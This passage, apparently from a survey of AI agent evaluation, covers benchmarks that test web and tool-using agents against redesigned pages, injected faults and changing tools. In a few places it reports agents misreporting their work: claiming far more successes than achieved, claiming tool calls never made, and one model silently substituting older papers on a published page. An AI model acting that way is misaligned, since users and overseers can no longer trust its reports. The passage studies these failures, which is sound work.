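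The last row of the table shows the effect of caching. Many providers charge less for input that repeats the beginning of a recent request, because they have stored the work of processing it. The 90% discount is an example. Caching makes polling much cheaper, but the cost of the repeated text still grows with the square of the number of checks. The cache usually expires after a while, so an agent that sleeps for a long time may pay full price again. Even then, 40 checks at full price would cost less than 240 checks at the discount.

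Another way to save tokens is to drop old checks from the record. If the scaffold kept only the last ten, the agent would read about 2.4 million tokens over 240 checks. But it might lose the starting number of emails, which a relative task requires. Dropping the oldest text also changes the beginning of the request, so the caching discount may no longer apply. The wait_for tool instead sends the model only what has changed on the page and leaves the agent's own record alone.

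Real costs can grow more slowly than the formula suggests. If agents had kept checking at the same rate, a wait four times as long would have used about 16 times as many tokens, but in SentinelBench the median cost with the sleep tool rose only fourfold. The agents may have slept for longer between checks, and some gave up early, which also saves money. A low cost per task is therefore a good result only if the agent was still monitoring when the event happened.

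## Testing agents against changing and faulty web pages

An assistant that books train tickets online has to cope with redesigned websites, pages that load slowly, and pop-ups that cover the button it needs. Several research teams have introduced such changes and faults to see how agents handle them.

### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | How a tester can introduce it |
|---|---|---|
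| Content | The calendar is full, or its text is in German | Edit the data that the replica loads at the start |
| Layout and page code | The search box moves to the bottom of the page | Put a new front end on the same data |
| Workflow | The user has to type a date instead of picking it from a calendar | Replace one control, or change how it responds |
| Delivery faults | The page loads slowly, an update fails or a pop-up appears | Delay or replace the site's replies on their way to the browser, or add the fault to the page |

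A real redesign often combines several of these changes. For instance, hiding the search box behind an icon changes both the layout and the steps the agent must take. New content can change the correct answer, so the tester has to recheck the reference answers. The other kinds of change normally don't affect the answer.

A replica's content and appearance are easy to vary if it reads them from a file. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps this way and gave seven agents 15 easy tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. Some versions of the apps had different colours or a font that was hard to read, and others had misleading descriptions or German text. Each agent's results were fairly stable within one version but varied much more across versions. The success rate of the small model Kimi-VL-3B ranged from 4% to 63%.

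### Changing one thing at a time

As in any controlled comparison, the tester changes one thing and keeps the task and data fixed. The test of success must also work on both versions of the page.

Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, do this with single controls. On their replica of a rail-ticket site, the agent picks the departure date from a pop-up calendar in one version and types it into a date field in the other. The site logs the same event either way, so one rule can check both. The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, 82 of which change exactly one control. For each control, the sensitivity gap is

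Δ = success rate on the original tasks − success rate on their variants.

A gap of zero means the choice of control made no difference on average. Emelyanov and colleagues have not published any gaps yet, because their leaderboard combines originals and variants in one score.

Even this design doesn't isolate a single cause. Replacing a calendar with a text field also changes the page's code, the number of clicks and the position of other elements. If the gap is large, the tester has to read the trajectories to find out why.

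Two checks make such a comparison more trustworthy. One is to have people try the changed version, to show that the task is still possible. The other is to run the agent twice on the unchanged version, since the difference between those runs gives an idea of how large a gap chance can produce.

### TimeWarp: three sites in six versions

TimeWarp, the benchmark by Ishmam and Marino, applies the same idea to whole websites. It has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop with about 1.18 million products. Each site comes in six versions with the same data. The first five imitate designs from about 2000 to 2025, and the sixth has a plain interface that doesn't represent any period.

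The oldest version of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents. In version 5 of the news site, the agent has to click an icon before it can type a search. Version 5 of the shop has pop-up adverts.

The benchmark has 231 goals, such as finding the colour of a camera adapter or ordering the cheapest nuts. Each can be tried on all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks. A program checks the agent's final answer by comparing text, numbers or lists, and only two goals need a language model as judge. After an order, the shop displays a confirmation code that the agent has to report.

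The program agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of one set of runs, but nearly all of those runs were successful, so the figure shows little about how the program treats wrong answers. Ishmam and Marino tested that separately with invented answers that were almost right.

People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version. The table shows some of the agents' success rates, in percent. A labelled screenshot has a number on each element the agent can use. An accessibility tree is a text outline of the page, which browsers also provide for screen readers.

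| Model and input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B, page code | 13.3 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B, labelled screenshot | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
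| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshot | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B, accessibility tree | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 | 20.4 |

Qwen-3 VL 8B varied by 18.8 points with labelled screenshots but by only 7.4 when it read the page's code. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the input. With plain screenshots, it completed 0.6% of the tasks, too few for a useful comparison.

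Much of the variation among agents that read text may be chance. Ishmam and Marino tested on 103 of the goals, with three runs each, and kept the rest for training. If an agent had the same 20% chance of success on every goal and version, its scores on the best and worst versions would still differ by about six points on average. Qwen-3 4B's gap was smaller than that, but the 18.8-point gap is far too large to explain by chance.

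TimeWarp's flip rate has the same weakness. It is the share of goals that an agent completes on at least one version and fails on at least one other, and it was 75% for Qwen-3 4B. Ishmam and Marino attribute these failures to the version. But with one run on each of six versions, an agent with a 20% chance of completing each goal on every version would have a flip rate of about 74% (1 − 0.8⁶), even though the version had no effect.

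Each version also changes appearance, code and workflow together, so the scores can't show which of them caused a fall.

### Fine-tuning on one version or several

Developers often fine-tune an agent, which means training its model further on examples of successful runs. For TimeWarp, GPT-5 produced the examples by following plans that people had checked. It was also given the desired answers, so its success on 757 of the 768 training tasks isn't evidence that large models cope well with redesigns.

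The table shows what happened to Qwen-3 4B, again in percent.

| Fine-tuned on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| All six | 39.8 | 35.6 | 40.8 | 36.6 | 34.9 | 38.5 |

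Fine-tuning on version 1 raised the score on that version by one point but lowered the score on version 5 by nine. A developer who tested only on version 1 would have missed the drop. Fine-tuning on the first five versions raised the scores on all five and on version 6, which was not in the training data. The average across all six versions rose from 20.4% to 37.7%.

Variety may not be the only reason. Five versions supply about five times as many examples as one, and adding version 6 also raised the scores on the other five by 4 to 9 points. A fairer comparison would use the same number of examples each time.

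The content of the training examples also mattered. When Qwen-3 4B learned only GPT-5's actions, training on all six versions lowered its average to 18.5%. It improved when it also learned GPT-5's written reasoning, plans and notes. The same method raised Llama-3.1 8B from 0.7% to 27.0%, but Qwen-3 4B Thinking, a version that reasons at length, fell slightly from 28.8% to 27.4%. These are all small models, so the results show more about what can go wrong in fine-tuning than about how the strongest assistants handle a redesign.

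### Network, server and script faults

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, add faults to existing benchmarks without changing the sites or the agents:

1. The tester routes the agent's web traffic through a proxy, a program between the browser and the site that can read and alter what passes through it.
2. A configuration file sets the type of fault and the requests it affects, such as the first visit to a page, every third visit or a few at random.
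3. The proxy delays or replaces the replies to those requests and passes on the others unchanged.
4. The agent carries on with whatever page it receives, and the benchmark scores the run as usual.

The team tested three faults. For a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and returned an error page. For a server error, it returned error code 500. For a script fault, it delayed JavaScript files by ten seconds, so some buttons and images looked broken or missing. A person would usually reload the page, and the team also tested a prompt that told the agent to do so.

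All the agents in the table used GPT-4o, each in a scaffold made for that kind of benchmark. Figures are success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to reload | Server error | Server error, told to reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

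Network errors cut success by at least 70% on every benchmark. On WebArena, the agents mostly gave up, and the average run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2. Telling the agents to reload helped in most cases, but it made no real difference to network errors on REAL. The paper's table shows near-complete recovery on WebVoyager, but its text gives a gain of only 0.25% for server errors there, so this result needs confirming.

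The scaffold explains some of the differences. WebVoyager's scaffold returns to Google when a page fails, which gave the agent another way to continue after a server error. Script delays of more than five seconds hurt agents whose scaffolds control the browser with a program called Playwright. The WebVoyager agent, which uses Selenium instead, got worse only when delays exceeded 30 seconds.

GPT-4o is an old model that completed few WebArena or REAL tasks even without faults, so the size of these drops may not apply to current assistants. Developers can also train agents to recover from faults. The journal version, *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2026), reports that fine-tuning the small model Qwen3-8B on runs that had recovered from a fault raised its recovery rate by 88.9%. This is a relative gain, so the rate could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 94%.

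### Shifting layouts, failed clicks and pop-ups

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested eight models on ten generated websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. Each model tried 149 tasks on the normal sites and again under six changes. The scores below are the average share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field, not the share of tasks completed.

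| Version | What changes | Checkpoints passed, % | Agents' steps | People's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54 | 62 | 7.0 |
| Noise | The page's code contains decoys and broken-up text | 50 | 64 | 7.0 |
| Chaos | Elements move, rotate or change size | 46 | 64 | 7.0 |
| Failure | 35% of actions have no effect | 46 | 67 | 10.3 |
| Pop-up | Windows interrupt the task | 43 | 73 | 9.7 |
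| Double-click, with a notice | Some single clicks no longer work | 31 | 87 | 7.8 |
| Double-click, no notice | The same, but the page doesn't explain it | 26 | 91 | 7.7 |

People completed every task, so all the changed tasks were possible. The agents coped fairly well with changes in appearance but badly when they had to double-click. In both double-click versions, agents took the same action at least twice in a row in about 96% of runs, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. Agents also claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

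The scaffold may be partly responsible for these results. Even on the clean sites, agents needed about nine times as many steps as people, and 58% of their runs contained repeated actions. The published prompt shortens the list of available actions, so a reader can't check how an agent was supposed to double-click. Bai and colleagues mention slow responses as a reason for the study, but none of the six changes simply delays a page, so testing the effect of slowness requires something like WAREX's proxy.

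Newer models still have trouble with unstable pages. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, six using GPT-5.5 and one using Claude Opus 4.8, on 207 web and phone tasks. It introduced 42 kinds of disturbance and counted a task as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Timing disturbances, such as delays and interruptions, reduced success by 35%. Misleading or contradictory content reduced it by 27%, unexpected responses to the agent's actions by 23%, and visual changes by 16%.

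Each run could last only ten steps, so an agent that used two to close a pop-up had eight left for the task. People finished within ten steps in a pilot study, but an agent that needs more steps than a person may fail because of the limit. Counting the best of three attempts also hides unreliability, which matters because a user normally gives an assistant one chance.

In both studies, visual changes did less harm than most other changes. This is consistent with TimeWarp's large gaps for screenshots, because TimeWarp's redesigns also change the workflow, and StressWeb's agents received the page's code along with the screenshots.

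### How realistic the changes are

Ishmam and Marino based the designs in TimeWarp on archived pages from real websites and measured how the versions differ. On the shop's pages, for example, the average number of elements an agent can use ranges from about 4 to 35 across versions. The code also follows the history of the web, moving from tables to more flexible layouts. But the team had to reconstruct the encyclopedia's 2001 article pages from its front page, and they don't claim that any version matches its period exactly.

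An agent's performance on past designs may also be a poor predictor of its performance on future ones. Models have probably seen many pages from every period during training, while a design from 2028 will be new to them. The closest available test of future designs fine-tuned an agent on version 1 and tested it on later versions. Its scores fell steadily as the designs got newer, but that test covers 25 years of change. Someone who maintains an assistant usually needs to know how it will perform over the next few months, and could learn more by testing it on two successive releases of the same site.

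The changes in StressWeb are further from ordinary web use. Some online file managers do require a double-click, but few shops do. A failure rate of 35% is also high. If a task takes seven actions, the chance that all of them work the first time is 5% (0.65⁷). With a failure rate of 1%, it would be 93%. Bai and colleagues chose 35% as a moderate level of stress. The rate is adjustable, but they published results for only one setting. The results help compare how agents recover, but they don't predict how often agents will fail in normal use.

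### Setting fault rates from logs

A tester can get more realistic fault rates from logs of an assistant's own web traffic, which a proxy can record. Logs of human visitors are less suitable because sites may treat automated browsers differently. For each page load, the tester needs the site, the time, the loading time and any error. Network logs don't always show failed clicks and pop-ups, so the tester has to count those in a sample of trajectories.

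Faults tend to come in groups, so a test should reproduce those groups as well as the average error rate, rather than scatter single errors at random. As an invented example, suppose the logs contain 20,000 page loads, of which 120 ended in a server error, and the errors came in 40 groups of three on average. The error rate is 0.6%. If errors were independent, a task with 15 page loads would have an 8.6% chance of at least one (1 − 0.994¹⁵). With the grouping, the chance is only about 3.4%, but an agent that encounters an error will often have to reload more than once.

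At such low rates, most test runs would contain no fault, and measuring recovery would take thousands of them. It is cheaper to force a fault in every run and then combine the result with the rate from the logs. If *q* is the share of tasks that meet a fault, *S*₀ the success rate without faults and *S*₁ the success rate with them, the expected success rate is

*S* = (1 − *q*)*S*₀ + *qS*₁.

Kara and colleagues measured GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena as 12.4% without faults and 5.3% with server errors, a relative fall of 57%. If 3.4% of tasks met such an error, the expected overall rate would be about 12.2%, a relative fall of only about 2%. This estimate holds only if the forced faults resemble the logged ones in length and in where they occur. A tester should also report faults during write actions separately, since an agent that reloads a payment page at the wrong moment may pay twice.

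## Testing agents when tools change, fail or disappear

An agent that works through tools instead of web pages is unaffected when a site's buttons move, but it needs each tool to remain available, accept the same inputs and return correct results.

### How often tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly MCP servers change by testing 1,869 servers listed on Smithery, a platform that hosts them, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, so the number of working servers fell by 28%. The paper's headline figure of 20.7% is the difference between the two shares in percentage points, not the share of servers that were down, which was 48% by the end.

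Tasks that need several servers are more likely to break. If 71.5% of working servers still work after eleven weeks and servers fail independently, there is a 26% chance that all four servers in a four-server task will still work (0.715⁴).

Most of the failures were "bad request" and "internal server error" replies, which Liu and colleagues attributed to incompatible updates. The error codes don't prove this, and some owners may have abandoned their servers. The survey also counted every server equally, however many people used it, so well-maintained services may last longer than the average server in the survey.

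The team also studied the published version histories of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of each server's initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%. These figures cover each server's whole history, however long, so they aren't yearly rates.

Testers should separate failures during a task from changes between tasks. They can test whether an agent recovers from failures during a task by injecting faults into its tool calls. Changes between tasks matter most when the agent relies on something it learned earlier, such as saved notes on how to book a train. Testing the effect of these changes requires at least two versions of the same tools.

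### Tool errors and stray events in Gaia2

Gaia2's Noise split tests how agents handle failures during a task. It takes 160 existing scenarios and adds random tool errors, changes to tools' signatures (their names and inputs) and irrelevant events, such as spam emails. The reference solutions stay the same because the verifier checks only write actions.

Froger and colleagues also tested Claude 4 Sonnet on the same 160 scenarios with different amounts of noise. The second row of the table follows from the first.

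| Noise level | None | Low | Medium (default) | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, % | 31.2 | 35.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| Scenarios passed, of 160 | 50 | 56 | 38 | 13 |

The higher score at low noise may be due to chance. It amounts to six scenarios out of 160, and with that many scenarios the difference between two scores has a standard error of about five points. In Froger and colleagues' main results, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 27.7% on the Noise split, which also uses the default noise level, compared with 23.8% here. So two measurements of what should be the same condition differ by as much as the gain at low noise. Even the drop from no noise to medium noise is only about one and a half standard errors, but the drop at high noise is far too large to be chance.

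The Noise split combines several disturbances, so its score doesn't show which of them hurt the agent's performance. A tester can find out by adding one at a time. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) does this for failed calls, rejecting each tool call with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At the same failure rate, tasks that need more calls have more failures on average, so anyone who reports a failure rate should also report how many calls the tasks need.

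### Whether the agent should retry or switch

Random failures make it hard to say what the agent should have done. If an error disappears on the next call, an agent that retries blindly looks robust. If the error persists, an agent can respond sensibly and still fail. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, therefore decide in advance what will work in each run:

- **Retry:** the original tool will work if the agent tries again.
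- **Switch:** one tool stays blocked for the whole run, but another can do the same job.
- **Stop:** every route to the goal is blocked, so the agent should tell the user.

Calls to tools that aren't blocked also have a 40% chance of going wrong, a deliberately severe rate, though calls to the same tool never go wrong more than twice in a row. The team tested seven models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks, and scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. MiniMax M2.5, for example, fell from 91.2% to 71.1% on telecom tasks.

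In *Bench2Robust*, a call that returns an explicit error never runs, so retrying is always safe. But with real services, a payment can go through just before the connection drops. Testers should include some faults where the write succeeds but the confirmation is lost. A good agent would check whether the payment exists before trying again.

The scaffold can also affect recovery by remembering earlier failures. *AnyAct* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that gives a tool lower priority if it has failed in previous tasks. In *Bench2Robust*, a small Qwen model's score rose from 20.1% to 36.9% when its scaffold supplied advice on recovery, including which tools could replace which. That scaffold also updated its statistics using the benchmark's verdict after each task, which an assistant in normal use wouldn't receive. With scaffolds like these, a score can depend on the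 order of the tasks, so testers should reset the memory between tasks or report the order.

### Errors that look like answers

A tool can also fail without returning an error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared explicit errors with plausible wrong values, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked on 24 tasks, with at most one fault per run. A language model read the tool's result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

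| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem, % | Same final state as a fault-free run, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 63.3 |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 39.9 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8 | 60.4 |

Agents noticed explicit errors in 91.3% of runs and wrong values in 58.8%. The second figure is probably too high, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded. If they raise false alarms at the same rate when a value is wrong, they noticed the wrong value itself in only about 44% of runs.

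The last column also needs a baseline, because two fault-free runs by the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly did harm. A tester who expected every run to match a single fault-free run would have blamed the other faults for differences that occur even without faults.

Wrong values had little effect on the final state, but the final state does not capture every error. If a tool returns the wrong bank balance and the agent passes it on, the database is still correct but the user is misinformed. A test of silent errors therefore has to check what the agent tells the user as well as what it changes.

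Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result, and the instruction made no measurable difference. Models that reason at length noticed 9 percentage points fewer of the faults than their ordinary counterparts and recovered about as often. This comparison covered only three pairs of models, so it may not hold for others.

A fair test of silent errors also has to give the agent a way to find them. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one agent had access to information that contradicted the error. Suppose a calendar tool gives 3 pm for a meeting that is at 2 pm. A careful agent could catch the mistake if the inbox holds a confirmation with the right time, but no agent could catch it without such evidence. Testers should plant this evidence and record whether the agent saw it before acting.

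### MCPEvol-Bench's eleven ways to change a tool

MCPEvol-Bench tests changes that happen between tasks. Liu and colleagues wrote 201 tasks for 123 MCP servers with 1,272 tools, then altered the servers using 11 kinds of change, called mutation operators, based on the version histories.

| What changes | Operators |
|---|---|
| The set of tools | Add a tool; replace one; remove one and move its function to another; add one and rewrite related descriptions |
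| A tool's inputs | Add optional inputs; change their limits, types or whether they are required; remove inputs; add or remove inputs and rewrite the tool's description |
| Descriptions only | Rewrite the description of the tool; of its inputs; of both |

In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 chose one operator for a server and edited the code, and DeepSeek-Chat tested the result. Agents tried every task three times: on the original servers, after three rounds of changes, and after five rounds.

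In one task, the user wants a high-speed train from Hangzhou to Beijing. The original ticket tool takes the stations and the date as inputs. An edit added two optional inputs, a minimum and a maximum price. GPT-5.4 set both to zero and found no trains. Its score fell from 10 to 4.

The scores below are averages of a language model's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how well the agent fulfilled the task.

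| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The percentages are relative changes in the judge's score. GPT-5.4's 13.7% drop is a loss of about one point out of ten, not a 13.7% increase in failed tasks.

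Liu and colleagues also combine the three scores into one by subtracting their standard deviation from their average. The combined score rewards stability too much to be useful for choosing a model. Gemma 4 ranks above GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 scored higher on the original servers and after both sets of changes.

Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points. Adding a tool and rewriting related descriptions lowered them by 0.90, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Removing a tool (−0.13), replacing one (+0.10) and removing inputs (+0.08) had little effect. These estimates are rough because when a server had undergone several changes, the team divided the effect equally among them, so part of a harmful change's effect could be attributed to a harmless one.

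When MCPEvol-Bench removes a tool, the tool's main function moves to another one, so the agent can still do the job. The small effect of removal therefore doesn't contradict Kraishan's result for missing tools. Together, the two results suggest that agents do much worse when a function disappears than when it moves to another tool.

### What the falls in MCPEvol-Bench measure

The falls in performance are weak evidence that agents adapt badly to change, because the agents start each task from scratch, read the current tool descriptions and don't know that an earlier version existed.

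The original servers also had an advantage because Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for them and kept only tasks that were solvable with them. Their check on real updates has the same problem. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with current versions of the servers and 6.63 with older ones. The team takes this as confirmation that updates cause trouble, even though the agent did worse with the older tools. Both results could simply mean that agents do best on the version the tasks were written for. A tester could check this by writing half the tasks for each version and keeping only those that people can complete on both.

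Some of the edits may also have broken tools without anyone noticing. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that needed repair after a software update. Some updates cause no error but change the result, for example by printing a priority as "3" instead of "Priority.HIGH". A check that used only typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input chosen from the update's release note reduced this to 6.5%. Anyone who edits tools for a test should include at least one input that depends on the edit.

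Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 extra modules for reflection, planning and memory. Memory helped most, raising its score after five rounds from 6.24 to 6.71. But they report these gains only for the altered servers, so the modules may help with difficult tasks in general rather than with change specifically.

### Δτ-Bench's six successive tool collections

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether an agent finds the best way to do a task as the tools change. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains, 397 of them for testing. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated user and changes data through tools.

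The tool collection has six successive versions, and the tools never change during a task. Between versions, some tools get new names or inputs, some split into several tools, and others merge into one. The old tools may stay available or disappear. Some descriptions also become incomplete or out of date. A program checks that everything the original tools could do is still possible.

Since the shortest way to do a task differs between versions, the benchmark needs a new reference path each time. It finds the path by dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by first solving shorter ones. Let *B*(*j*) be the fewest calls needed for the first *j* steps of a task, with *B*(0) = 0. Then

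*B*(*j*) = min [*B*(*i*) + *c*],

where the minimum covers every available way of doing steps *i* + 1 to *j* together, and *c* is the number of calls it takes.

As an invented example, suppose a task has four steps: find the customer, find the booking, cancel it and refund the money. In the current version, one tool can do the first two steps together. Cancelling now takes two calls, but a new tool cancels and refunds in one. The calculation goes as follows:

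| Steps completed | Options | Fewest calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the customer | 1 call | 1 |
| 2. Find the booking | 1 + 1 calls separately, or 1 with the combined tool | 1 |
| 3. Cancel | 1 + 2 calls | 3 |
| 4. Refund | 3 + 1 calls separately, or 1 + 1 with the new tool | 2 |

The reference path has two calls. An agent that found the customer and the booking separately, cancelled in two calls and then refunded the money would make five calls. It would still complete the task, so an ordinary success rate would not reflect the three unnecessary calls.

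The efficiency measure gives a failed task 0. For a successful one, it divides the number of calls on the reference path by the number the agent made, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks:

| Task | Reference path | Agent's calls | Result | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | Success | 0.40 |
| B | 3 | 3 | Success | 1.00 |
| C | 4 | 6 | Failure | 0 |

Its success rate is 67% and its efficiency is 47%. Dividing efficiency by success rate gives 70%, its average efficiency on the tasks it completed. A second version of the efficiency measure replaces the number of calls with a cost that a language model assigned to each tool.

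Efficiency and caution can conflict. An agent that makes an extra call to check a suspicious result gets a lower efficiency score in Δτ-Bench, while Gaia2 lets agents read as much as they like without penalty. A low efficiency score can therefore reflect caution, so evaluators have reason to look at the trajectories before concluding that an agent wasted calls.

### Results on Δτ-Bench

The table shows five of the nine agents that Qiao and colleagues tested, in percent.

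| Agent | Success | Efficiency | Efficiency on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.3 | 26.9 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.7 | 25.5 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.3 | 13.5 | 40.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 19.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 23.1 | 72.8 |

GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, had the highest success rate, at 42.3%. Without Codex, its success rate was 10.5 percentage points lower, so the scaffold mattered about as much as the choice of model. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.5 did without Codex, but used far more calls.

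GPT-5.5 in Codex retrieved 90% of the relevant tools, but only 20% of the tools it retrieved were relevant. For a reference path of ten tools, the agent would retrieve about 45 tools, including about nine of the ten. The 20% figure slightly overstates the problem because only tools on the reference path count as relevant, so an older tool that could still do the job counts as a mistake.

To find out what holds agents back, the team gave DeepSeek-V3.2 increasing amounts of help. Success and efficiency rose when it received only the current tools it needed. Also giving it the reference path brought no further improvement, so the remaining failures seem to come from using the tools badly rather than from choosing the wrong path.

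As with MCPEvol-Bench, these scores mainly reflect how hard it is to work with a large and confusing set of tools. To study change itself, Qiao and colleagues let agents build a library of written skills from earlier runs. They tested four existing methods for building such libraries, and in the first version of the tools, all four helped the agent do better than it did without a library. But in versions three and five, the agent did worse with AutoSkill, one of the four methods, than without a library.

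In another experiment, the team compared a library they updated each time with one they left unchanged after the first version. The average success rate was 36.8% with the updated library and 33.9% with the unchanged one for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 40.8% and 39.6% for GPT-5.5. Outdated notes did much less harm than one might expect, perhaps because many old tools remained available. With GPT-5.5, rebuilding the library from scratch each time was no better than leaving it unchanged, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it was only slightly better.

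Testers can check their own assistant the same way, by running it with and without its saved notes on both the old and the new tools. If the notes help on the old tools but hurt on the new ones, the problem is outdated knowledge. If scores fall equally on the new tools with and without the notes, the new tools are harder to use.

### Cached and simulated services

As Liu and colleagues note, early tool benchmarks called real online services, and their results became unstable when services changed or shut down. StableToolBench, which Guo, Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the live services with stored replies. When no stored reply exists, a language model can imitate the service.

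This is a sensible way to compare two models, because both get working tools. But it hides several things that matter in real use:

- **Outages and updates.** A stored reply is always available, and it keeps the format it had on the day of recording.
- **Rejected inputs.** A language model that imitates a service may accept a date format that the real one would refuse.
- **Wrong values.** The imitation may invent a plausible answer, which is the sort of error agents are worst at noticing.
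- **Effects of write actions.** If the agent places an order and then asks for a list of orders, a reply recorded earlier won't include the new one.

A high score with such substitutes shows that an agent can plan with working tools, but not how it would cope with the services as they are today.

MCPEvol-Bench has a milder version of this weakness. Its servers run from fixed local copies, and the team excluded servers that need an access key. Liu and colleagues say these usually change more often because companies maintain them, so the benchmark may lack some of the most active servers.

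Testers can combine stable tools with realistic failures by first measuring the agent's score on a stable copy of the tools, then adding faults or updates one at a time.

### When no working tool remains

Sometimes an agent should leave a task unfinished and honestly tell the user so, but few benchmarks reward this. *Bench2Robust* blocks every way to complete the task in some of its training runs, but leaves such runs out of its scores because the benchmarks it builds on give no credit for stopping. It also does not reward stopping during training, because agents might learn to give up too soon.

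One solution is to write three versions of each task, for the retry, switch and stop cases, and report the results for each case separately. The table shows how three simple strategies would perform.

| What the agent does after an error | Retrying works | Another tool works | Nothing works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries until it runs out of steps | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Stops at once and tells the user | Fail | Fail | Pass |
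| Retries, then tries other tools, then tells the user | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The tester also has to decide what counts as a pass when nothing works. *AgentCheck* (2026) has criteria for 12 types of fault. For instance, an agent that gets an error should report it and not invent a value. If it lacks permission, it should say so and not look for a way around the restriction. If a calendar tool returns no appointments because its connection is broken, the agent shouldn't tell the user that the afternoon is free.

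A reasonable set of criteria would be:

1. The agent tried the alternatives that were available.
2. It made no changes that the user hadn't asked for.
3. Its final message says which part of the task it couldn't do, and why.
4. Every action and value it reports matches a tool result in the trajectory.

The last criterion matters because agents sometimes report work they haven't done. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts cases in which an agent claims to have used a tool without calling one. A program can catch many of these by comparing the final message with the record of calls, but it may miss a subtler failure from MCPEvol-Bench, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was supposed to publish a web page with the five latest papers on a topic. When it couldn't fetch them, it filled the page with older papers, mostly from 2023. The page went online, so a test that checked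 only whether it existed would have passed the agent.

If a task is meant to be impossible, the tester has to check that it really is. *Accepted but Wrong* includes tasks with no safe repair, confirmed by trying every repair in its collection. But in an earlier study by the same team, four such tasks became possible once the result no longer had to match the old program's output exactly. Everyday requests can also be ambiguous about what counts as success. If the cab app is down, "book me a cab" may be impossible, but an agent with a working phone tool could still call a cab firm. Having a few people attempt the task with the same broken tools is a good way to find such alternatives before testing agents.

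## Scoring tasks whose correct outcome changes

For a fixed question set, a program can compare the agent's answer with a stored one. This doesn't work when a price changes during the run, or when the right action depends on whether a friend has replied. Testers have four main ways to score such tasks, and many benchmarks combine them.

| Method | What the tester compares | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
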